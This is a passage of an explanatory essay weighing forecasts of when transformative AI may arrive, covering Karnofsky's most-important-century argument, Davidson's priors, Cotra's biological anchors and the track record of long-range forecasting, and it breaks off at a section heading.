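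Some effects may also bypass the speed limits. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it. Karnofsky's transformation would start with AI that does research, which a few companies could use in their own work long before most firms changed how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. This is the main point of disagreement, and they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems do learn to improve themselves.

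### Two centuries or ten millennia

Karnofsky replies that two centuries of steady growth are a small part of economic history. For most of the last ten thousand years the world economy hardly grew by modern standards, and then it sped up so much that it has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. Someone in 1750 who had predicted the next two centuries from the previous twenty would have missed the industrial revolution. Using the last two centuries as the reference class suggests that growth will stay steady, but using the last ten millennia suggests that it will accelerate.

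In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman extended the long acceleration and got explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, beginning between 2043 and 2065. This is the same kind of projection as von Foerster's population curve, which went wrong within a few decades. Karnofsky says there are good reasons not to put much weight on Roodman's projection as a forecast, and uses it instead to show that very fast growth would be less of a break with the past than the last two centuries suggest.

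Karnofsky also points out that growth can't continue at today's rate for more than about another 8,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would by then have grown by a factor of roughly 10<sup>69</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Steady growth must therefore end, but that could be thousands of years away, and it could end in stagnation. Another report he cites, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

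People who agree to use ten millennia can still get very different answers. If farming and industry were the only changes comparable to transformative AI, two changes in a hundred centuries suggest a chance of about 2% per century. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also starts from two such changes, but he assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Since most progress is recent, this gives a chance of up to 1 in 130 per year, or about 54% over a century. He treats the figure as an upper limit for AI, which is only one of the things that could transform society.

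Fisher and Severini argue that science can't settle how far back a forecaster should look. That seems right, but a forecaster can still choose a period that suits the question. The recent record is probably the better guide to the next ten years, because today's economy is far more like last decade's than ancient Egypt's. That record is a poor guide to whether the pace can change, because it begins just after the pace last changed.

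### The record of AI hype

People have often announced that technology was about to transform everything. In the early twentieth century, according to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction Prospect cites in its account of slow adoption in medicine. Someone who treats today's forecasts as the latest in this series will expect them to fail too.

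The record of premature forecasts of human-level AI is shorter than many people think. Karnofsky relies on a review of past AI forecasts by Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had become cautious after the earlier optimism. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs built for narrow tasks. On this account, AI experts as a group expected human-level machines too soon only once, so the record provides only a weak base rate.

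A long series of failed predictions would be a good reason to distrust people who announce dates, but a much weaker reason to think that the invention is far away. People tend to predict an invention over and over until someone makes it, so most inventions that do arrive have failed predictions behind them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's collection of past AI predictions makes it possible to check how badly forecasters have done.

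Sceptics who extrapolate have also made mistakes. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of predictions of runaway technological progress, argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that the US figure is now about 92% and still rising.

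### The most important century

A more abstract argument starts from the number of centuries there will ever be, only one of which can be the most important. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* argues along these lines, and Karnofsky gives a version with his own figures. Humans have existed for 50,000 to 5 million years, depending on how one defines them, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, so the chance that a century picked at random is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

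Karnofsky puts the chance that ours is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15% to 30%. This range roughly follows from three of his other estimates. He gives transformative AI a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2100. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over can create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives about 17%.

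His reply to the hinge argument is that this century is not a random one. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive now are among the very earliest, and early centuries could plausibly shape all the later ones. Most past centuries also had few people and almost no cumulative technological progress. He thinks one could reasonably assign a 10% chance to humans launching a galaxy-wide civilization within the next hundred centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He acknowledges that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

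A gap of that size is easier to close than it sounds. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test comes back positive 200 times as often for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result then raises the chance of having the disease from 0.1% to about 17%. Karnofsky's equivalent of the test result is what people already know about this century. Economic growth has been far faster than in most of history, and in well under a hundred years researchers went from the first programmable electronic computers to machines that rival people at recognizing speech and images. Such developments are surely more common in very important centuries, but nobody can say whether they are 200 times as common or only five times. Karnofsky also grants that many people throughout history have thought their own cause was hugely important, and that most must have been wrong.

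The hinge argument has much less bearing on whether transformative AI will arrive, because several centuries could each bring a great transformation even though only one can be the most important. Someone could accept the lowest of these priors and still expect transformative AI by 2100.

### Multiplying the steps

Fisher and Severini think that people who expect human-level AI soon have a lot to justify. Such people must hold that non-biological intelligence is possible and that others could recognize it, that history's long-run patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who gives the outcome only a 10% chance has much less to justify.

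In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) answer a contest question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took the question to mean that such AI must be in large-scale use by 2043. They list ten things that must all happen for this to occur, and estimate the probability of each assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

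| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
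| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to get a low answer. To reach even 10% overall, the ten steps would have to average about 79%. People are often reluctant to state very high probabilities, and the effect of this caution compounds over a long list. If ten steps are each 99% likely, they all happen about 90% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who writes 90% for each gets 35%.

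A larger bias arises when the steps have a common cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to turn out fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. All five steps then happen 59% of the time if progress is fast and almost never if it is slow, so their combined chance is about 30%. Multiplying each step's overall 50% chance gives only about 3%. To get the right answer by multiplying, the forecaster has to raise her estimate after each success, because each success is evidence that progress is fast. Her estimate rises to 82% for the second step and to almost 90% for the later ones.

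Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives too low an estimate if one of the steps isn't necessary. If three independent routes to a goal each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. A forecaster who describes only one route will miss most of that chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided both errors. They say their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and their only specific technical assumption is that the AI will run on semiconductor chips. They also say their probabilities take the earlier steps into account. They assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but would also have tighter regulation and a higher risk of war, because a country might attack if it saw a rival about to win. This is a fair answer, since links between steps can lower the product of the probabilities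 as well as raise it. But it doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount, and people find it hard to imagine that several unfamiliar things have already happened.

The 16% for running costs lowers the product more than any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, and that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. Davidson uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is at least 100,000 times lower. If Carlsmith is right, most of the gap disappears. Raising this step to 80% would bring the total only to 2%, so anyone who thinks the answer is 10% has to disagree with several of the estimates.

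The 0.4% estimate is also for a very demanding event. AI that did superhuman work at high cost would not count, and neither would AI that automated science but could not do a plumber's job. Yet either might transform the world in Karnofsky's sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect "stunning advancements in AI" by 2043, and think transformative AGI is considerably more likely after that date.

### Counting years of failure

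Researchers have been trying to build AGI since at least 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field, and people sometimes cite their failure so far as a reason to expect more failure. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to measure how strong this reason is. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by the end of 2036.

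He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Each year of AI research counts as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. The rule treats all values of this chance as equally likely at first, and after $n$ failures it gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the rule also implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

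Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance in the first year. If it is 1 in $N$, then in the simplest version of his model, the chance in the next year after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Suppose the first-year chance is 1 in 300 and there have been 65 failed years. The chance for the next year is 1 in 365, so the chance of another failure is 364/365. The year after that it is 365/366, and so on. Over 15 years the chance of failing every time is

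$$\frac{364}{365}\times\frac{365}{366}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{364}{379}$$

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 364/379, or about 4%. Davidson counts 64 failures with 16 years to go and gets 4.2%.

Sixty-five years of failure have lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. Someone who starts with 1 in 300 gives AGI an even chance of taking 300 years or more, so 65 years without it should not surprise her much. The result of Davidson's formula depends mainly on the first-year chance, which he bases on several reference classes. The last column below shows the result for each class.

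| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that serious scientific fields try to build: optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Changes that transformed work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 6.4% |
| Technologies that serious scientific fields try to build: conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
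| The same class: lower limit | 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |

Davidson thinks the most relevant class is technologies that scientific fields set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tries to correct for having picked successes. The best data are on mathematical conjectures, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says another person could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

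Starting the count earlier than 1956 makes less difference than one might expect, because a year in ancient Babylon contained much less innovation than a recent one. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year counts equally, seven thousand years of failure lower the chance by 2036 to 0.2%. When Davidson instead weights each year by economic growth, everything before 1956 amounts to about 220 modern years of trying, and the chance is 2.7%.

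The same reasoning raises the estimate if effort is growing unusually fast. Davidson next counts each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as one trial. He uses American data to put normal growth for a research field at 4.3% a year, and the growth in published papers to put AI's at about 11%. At those rates, each year of AI research has about two and a half times as many trials as a normal year. The 64 past years then count as about 159 failures, and the next 16 as about 40 new attempts. With the same 1 in 300, the chance of success is 1 − 458/498, or about 8%.

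Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expects it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He considers two figures for spending on the largest system in 2036, a cautious $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had already passed the cautious figure. This method first gives a probability of about 10%. Davidson raises it to 15%, mainly by giving half the weight to a much later starting date, because failures on computers far weaker than a brain may be weak evidence.

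He gives a weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting, which produce estimates of 4%, 8% and 15%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is about 8%, his central estimate for 2036. His estimate ranges from 1% under less favorable assumptions to 18% under more favorable ones.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's model, called the model useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or what chance it had. The complaint is partly fair, since AI research is not a series of separate gambles. Davidson replies that the trials are just a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, and that his choice of inputs affects the answer much more than the form of the model. He also admits that the model ignores how close researchers seem to be to AGI,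 which for some people is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high.

Davidson finds that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% has to assume that, when research began, AGI was probably hundreds or thousands of years away. There may be good grounds for that assumption, but researchers' failure so far adds little support for it. Even his lower limit of 1 in 3,000 for the first year of research gives about a 1 in 200 chance by 2036, which is small but far from negligible.

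Karnofsky says that Davidson's figures are "not much lower" than his own, which is true for 2036 (8% against a little over 10%) but less true for later dates. Davidson's central estimates are about 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, while Karnofsky's are 50% and two in three. Measured as odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), Karnofsky's figures are about seven times Davidson's for 2060 and eight times for 2100. Someone who starts from Davidson's prior needs fairly strong evidence from what is happening in AI itself to reach Karnofsky's figures.

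## The view that a missing trend is no reason for dismissal

Karnofsky looks for that evidence in the causes of AI progress because he doubts that the visible effects will give much notice. He claims that people will eventually build transformative AI if society and computing keep advancing, but that it may not seem to be on the way until shortly before it arrives. If he is right on both counts, waiting for a visible trend is a poor way to judge when it will come. A forecaster does better to find the drivers of progress and work out what happens when they reach a certain level.

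He thinks transformative AI will come eventually because the human brain shows that it can be built. Billions of brains exist, and growing one takes no rare materials, so he thinks engineers should at some point be able to reproduce the important parts of what a brain does. He calls the outcome "inevitable" in a sense, but offers this as a background view and doesn't argue for it at length. People might still ban the work, stop funding it or fail to find a design, though even Davidson gave only 10% weight to AGI being impossible.

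### Why AI need not pass through human stages

Karnofsky says nobody can count on AI advancing in a way that makes forecasting easy. In one of his examples, an AI system passes a fourth-grade science exam, a few years later one passes the fifth-grade exam, and so on up to a doctorate and then research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Anyone plotting the grades could then predict the arrival of machine scientists decades ahead. In another, machines take over jobs in the order many people imagine, starting with truck drivers, moving on to teachers and doctors, and ending with scientists.

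AI systems might instead match insects at the hardest things they can do, then mice, then monkeys, then people. All of schooling falls within the last step, so AI might not match a fourth-grader until very near the end. Or AI might learn to do whatever a person can do with one second of thought, then with ten seconds, and so on. Even with a human child, someone who had never seen a person grow up would not know after eight years of watching that the child was about a third of the way to being able to make an important scientific discovery.

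Since then, AI has followed the school sequence more closely than this might suggest. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. He had expected roughly this. The order of jobs has been more surprising, because he also said that models were furthest ahead in programming, which few people had expected to come before truck driving.

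Amodei was most surprised by how few people had noticed. General impressions of AI progress can also change while progress stays steady. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes experts moving toward early dates for AGI around the start of 2025, becoming sceptical later that year and swinging back in early 2026. AI systems kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout this period.

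### Water, an epidemic, the climate and the sun

Suppose the water on the stove has warmed from 70°F to 150°F in eight minutes. At that rate it will reach 212°F and start to boil about six minutes later. The forecaster can predict this without tracking bubbles, but she has to know that water boils at 212°F. Someone who had never seen water boil could plot the same temperatures just as accurately and would expect only hotter water.

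Karnofsky's main real example is Covid-19 in January 2020, when there were few deaths and no sense of a global emergency, but the number of cases was growing fast. The World Health Organization's first situation report counted 282 confirmed cases as of January 20, nearly all in China. Its report for March 22 counted 292,142. If a number doubles every $d$ days, the time it takes to grow from $N_0$ to $N$ is

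$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{N}{N_0}$$

The count grew about a thousandfold in 62 days. That takes ten doublings, so the count doubled about every six days on average, and roughly half of all the cases appeared in the last six days.

Cases rose faster in Italy, from 229 confirmed on February 24 to 101,739 on March 30, doubling about every four days. Italy had about 5,200 intensive-care beds, and in early March about one in ten current patients was in intensive care. At that ratio, about 52,000 simultaneous patients would fill every bed. On February 24, when most Italian hospitals still looked normal, that number was less than eight doublings away, or about a month.

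The growth was much less regular than these averages suggest. Between January 20 and January 31, the world count rose from 282 to 9,826, doubling about every two days, partly because laboratories were catching up on tests. Anyone who extended that curve would have expected more than 300,000 cases by February 11, when the actual count was about 43,000. China's lockdown then slowed the growth there, before outbreaks elsewhere became the main source of new cases. The January figures showed a serious risk of a global emergency, which is all Karnofsky says they showed, but no one could have used them to predict when it would happen.

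Similar growth does not always lead to catastrophe. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, without further measures, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases of Ebola by the following January, including unreported ones. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases, after aid arrived and people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, because it assumed no further measures would be taken.

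Climatologists also start from a cause, projecting greenhouse gas emissions and then working out the warming. Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3°C, according to the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Karnofsky points out that someone looking only at past temperatures would reasonably pick the lowest of the published projections for 2100. Past temperatures do show warming in this case, but extending the trend could greatly understate the change.

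The last example is the sun, which will run out of hydrogen in its core in about five billion years. Earth is not getting colder or darker as a result, and the sun is slowly getting brighter, so a person who extended the visible trend would get the direction wrong. Astronomers know the hydrogen will run out because they understand nuclear fusion and can see other stars at later stages.

### Three conditions and how AI meets them

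A forecast of this kind needs a driver that changes regularly, a known link between the driver and the outcome, and at least a rough idea of the threshold at which the outcome occurs. The table shows how far each case meets these conditions.

| Case | Driver | Link to the outcome | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Temperature, rising steadily | Familiar physics | 212°F at sea level |
| Covid-19 | Infections, doubling every few days until people intervene | The share of patients who need a hospital bed | The number of beds |
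| Climate | Emissions, which depend partly on policy | The physics of heat-trapping gases | No single level; harm grows with warming |
| Sun | Hydrogen used up in the core | Nuclear physics and observations of other stars | No hydrogen left in the core |
| AI | Computing power, with better algorithms and more spending | More computing makes better models, but no law says how much better at research | Disputed across many factors of ten |

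In the first four examples, people learned the link and the threshold largely from earlier cases, such as other pans of water, other epidemics and other stars. Nobody has observed an earlier case of a civilization automating its science. Karnofsky himself says the best available method for forecasting AI is less trustworthy than the methods in these examples, because it is more complicated than modeling an epidemic and has nothing like the decades of expert work behind climate models.

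AI comes closest to having a regular driver. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the method Karnofsky relies on, separates growth in usable computing power into better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. Each has a record that forecasters can extend. But computing power no longer seems to explain all the progress. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), the research organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tests almost twice as fast as a year earlier. The speedup came from AI helping the company improve its models, and more computing could not explain it. A driver that speeds itself up is harder to extrapolate, though in this case forecasters would err by expecting AI too late.

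Training adjusts the network of artificial neurons in today's AI models through a vast amount of trial and error until it gives better answers. Larger networks with more training can learn harder tasks, and researchers have found smooth curves relating computing power to how well a model predicts text. The link between computing power and scientific discovery is weaker, since no comparable curve relates the two.

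Some critics go further and say that no amount of training will be enough, because models only recognize patterns and don't truly understand anything. Karnofsky thinks they may be right but wouldn't bet on it. He suspects that understanding may just be very good pattern recognition, since people's reasoning also tends to break down in unfamiliar situations. He adds that the critics have not been able to predict which tasks would stay hard for AI. To rule out transformative AI in the next few decades, they would also have to show that researchers can't find the missing ideas in that time. It is fair to ask this of someone who is confident that transformative AI is far off, but not of someone who is merely unsure about the link.

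### Biological anchors

The threshold is the hardest part to estimate. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried in her 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, then asked how much computation it took to "train" the brain. She used six hypotheses, called anchors, because there is no single right way to count this.

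One way is to count the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, thirty years (about a billion seconds) comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the other extreme, Cotra counted all the operations performed by animal nervous systems since evolution began, which she put at about 10<sup>41</sup>. The two figures differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>.

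Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume that a company trains a very large network by methods like today's. The computation needed then depends on the size of the network and on how long it must work before its work can be scored. Cotra set the size at about ten times the human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. A million attempts at choosing the next word in a sentence take much less computation than a million attempts at a months-long research project. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, reports that she gave 15% to short attempts, 30% to medium ones and 20% to long ones, with the rest on other anchors.

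Reviewers disputed this part of the analysis more than any other. Many long tasks are a series of short ones, and a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly. If research can be split up this way, the threshold is far lower than if a model has to learn from whole projects.

Karnofsky reports that in 2021 it would have cost about a million trillion dollars to train such a network on the longest tasks. Cotra expected that AI companies might one day be able to spend $1 trillion. The cost would have to fall by a factor of a million to meet that budget, which would take 20 halvings, or 40 years if it halved every two years. If the real threshold were a thousand times higher, it would take ten more halvings, or another 20 years. The same calculation applies to an epidemic. When a driver grows exponentially, even a very large mistake about the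 threshold moves the date by only a few decades, provided that the growth continues. However, the full range from childhood to evolution covers about 56 doublings, which would take more than a century at that pace.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that, after weighing the anchors, she had put the chance of transformative AI at about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. She now moved the 50% date about ten years earlier.

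The main objection is that the brain may be no guide to the threshold. Airplanes use energy very differently from birds, and engineers may need far more computation than nature did, or far less. *Bio Anchors*, an online guide to the dispute, recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects Cotra's estimate to fail as earlier estimates from biology did. In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010. On Yudkowsky's account, Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. But Yudkowsky believes that new methods will probably make AI arrive sooner than Cotra estimated, so his objection doesn't support the view that AI is far away.

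Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes most of this. He thinks companies almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute trial and error on long tasks, and that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle. A climate model includes every major factor its makers can identify, while Cotra's model leaves out some that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of finding the right training data. He therefore uses Cotra's model only to set rough limits on which probabilities are reasonable. The table gives his own 2021 estimates, the limits beyond which he would struggle to understand someone's reasons, and the results of the 2017 survey of AI researchers, as summarized in his *AI Timelines*.

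| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | His limits | Survey of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% | 10% to 50% | about 20% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% | about 50% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% | about 70% |

His reasoning for 2060 shows how much judgment goes into these numbers. By then, on Cotra's projections, companies will be able to afford almost any training run anyone thinks necessary. They will also have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles, about as long as the time between the Apple IIe computer and 2021. He would be mildly surprised if nobody had succeeded. On most subjects he would translate that into a 60% to 65% chance of success, but here he lowers it to 50% because he accepts some burden of proof.

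The limits depend on whether computing power can make up for missing ideas. If it can, a high estimate of the threshold gives a latest plausible date. But Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no such date if some essential skill can't be learned through any amount of trial and error.

In March 2022, Holden Karnofsky told Tyler Cowen that he could not see how anyone would put the chance of transformative AI this century much below one in three. His email, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), compares the situation to early January 2020, when people knew enough about Covid-19 to be very alert but not enough to be sure.

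He joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife co-founded the company and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in it. That July, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that once AI can do AI research as well as people can, he sees a 50% chance that the following six to twelve months bring as much progress as several earlier years. In his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a "reasonable probability" of AI crossing the company's high thresholds for automated AI research and for weapons of mass destruction within two years. This is the leaders' expectation, and those thresholds are not the same as transformative AI, but it suggests a much earlier date than his 2021 figures did.

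### How much a missing trend should count

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years. She then looks for a visible trend toward it and finds none. How far should she lower her estimate? By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on how likely she was to find no trend if AI was near, and how likely if it was not. Say she puts these chances at 0.7 and 0.95. Then

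$$P(\text{near}\mid\text{no trend})=\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.95}\approx0.076$$

Her estimate falls from 10% to about 7.6%. The missing trend is only weak evidence against near arrival, because she would probably have seen no trend in either case.

Someone who thinks AI must pass through human stages would choose a figure much lower than 0.7. The next table keeps everything else the same.

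| Chance of no visible trend if AI is near | Chance that AI is near, after finding no trend |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |

The estimate drops below 1% only if visible signs would precede a near arrival more than nine times in ten. Some outcomes do have such reliable signs. World population can't pass 10 billion next year without being close to 10 billion this year, so the current figure of a little over 8 billion rules that out. If AI could reach the level of a scientist only by progressing through the school grades over several decades, the lack of a machine that could pass fourth grade would have been nearly as decisive.

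The strength of the evidence from a missing trend also depends on the period being forecast. On January 20, 2020, the empty beds in Italian hospitals were good evidence that the hospitals would not overflow that week, but almost no evidence about March. Similarly, an ordinary-looking economy is stronger evidence against a transformation next year than against one by 2060.

The calculation never raises the estimate. It shows only that a missing trend is a poor reason to lower it much, so the forecaster still needs another reason to believe in 10% or more. The falling price of computing is not enough, because it would have fallen whether or not cheap computing leads to transformative AI. She needs evidence about whether it does, and about how much computing that would take. For example, if models gained broad new abilities as they approached the size of the human brain, and she thought this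 was three times as likely if transformative AI was near than if it was not, her estimate would rise from 7.6% to about 20%.

Finding a trend would change her estimate much more than finding none. With the original figures, a trend had a 30% chance of appearing if AI was near and a 5% chance if it was not, so seeing one would raise her estimate from 10% to 40%. This matters more now than it did in 2021 because several groups have begun to publish steadily rising measures of what AI can do.

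### Timing and the choice of driver

Critics can accept that transformative AI is coming eventually and point out that we can't infer from this when it will arrive. Human brains were just as good a proof in 1750 that thinking machines are possible, but nobody could have built one within a century. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive within the next thousand years, but considers every year equally likely, should give it a 1.5% chance in the next 15 years and 8% in the next 80, far below Karnofsky's figures.

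To support his dates, Karnofsky points to the growth of computing power rather than to inevitability. He says it will pass through most of the plausible range this century. In 2021 no company could afford to train a network the size of a human brain, and by 2100, on Cotra's projections, a company could afford as many operations as all the animals in history have performed. If computing is the main obstacle, the coming decades are much more likely to bring transformative AI than an average decade in the next thousand years. This is a serious argument, but the date still depends on how quickly researchers can remove the other obstacles, which nobody has a good way to measure. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that there "just isn't enough evidence to pin it down", and he thinks people should plan for a wide range of dates.

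A harder problem is that forecasters can choose whichever driver supports the conclusion they want. Many things are growing exponentially at any time, and Henry Adams found one such trend in coal. Even people who agree that computing matters have disagreed about what to count. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that her original method had not separately considered the quantity of training data, which later research showed to be important. The predicted outcome can also shift. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century* complains that Karnofsky's claims are vague and seem to change. A threshold means little if people can't agree on what happens when AI crosses it.

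A driver picked to suit a conclusion would probably have given false alarms in the past, so we can test a driver by applying it to earlier dates. In 2021 Karnofsky applied this test to an argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI to bring about a point of no return by 2036. Kokotajlo argued that this could happen in many ways, and that doubters would be right only if all of them failed. Karnofsky replied that there had been many possible ways in 1970 and 1990 too. Kokotajlo listed what had changed since, including networks approaching the size of the human brain. He admitted that someone in 2006 could have made a similar list, and that he would need to wipe his memory and go back to that year to know whether he would have been just as optimistic.

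Cotra's method does fairly well on this test. By her estimates, the largest AI models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, so someone using her method in 1990 would not have expected transformative AI within 15 years. But Moravec was already comparing computers with brains in 1988, and the date he predicted was too early. Cotra corrected his mistake about training with hindsight, which is easier than avoiding it in advance.

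Forecasters can also check whether several drivers lead to similar forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, combines three methods for predicting when AI will be able to take over programming, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them. One method tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, and another tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters are much more uncertain about the threshold for task length, because it is hard to say how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer.

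The first method depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will be able to complete half of the programming tasks that would take a person years or decades, have easily checked results, and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at only a little under 30%. A forecaster who plotted only the easily checked tasks would think AI had already passed the threshold.

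People who follow much the same evidence can still give very different probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discuss whether AI will rapidly improve itself until it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, so their odds differ by a factor of at least four. They agree that this isn't a large disagreement and that the world needs a plan either way.

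## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what will happen before 2029, so events will soon settle part of their dispute. Nobody can check Karnofsky's forecasts for 2060 and 2100 that soon. The nearest substitute is to check how much of what people forecast decades ago came true.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a record of how accurate long-range forecasts have been and concluded that it is hard to learn much from it. Some old forecasts are easy to check. In 1980, forecasters predicted that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 (it had about 6.1 billion), and in 1972 others predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by then (it reached about 370). But in a 1964 study, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to come into use between 1972 and 1988, without saying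 how accurate a reliable forecast is. They also expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, a term that might cover a chess computer or a program that did well only on IQ tests.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found two sources, neither of which had figures for that exact year. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can test their calibration. There is usually nothing to compare their accuracy with either, and a forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only the obvious. Muehlhauser adds that many forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever checked how the forecasts turned out.

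### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

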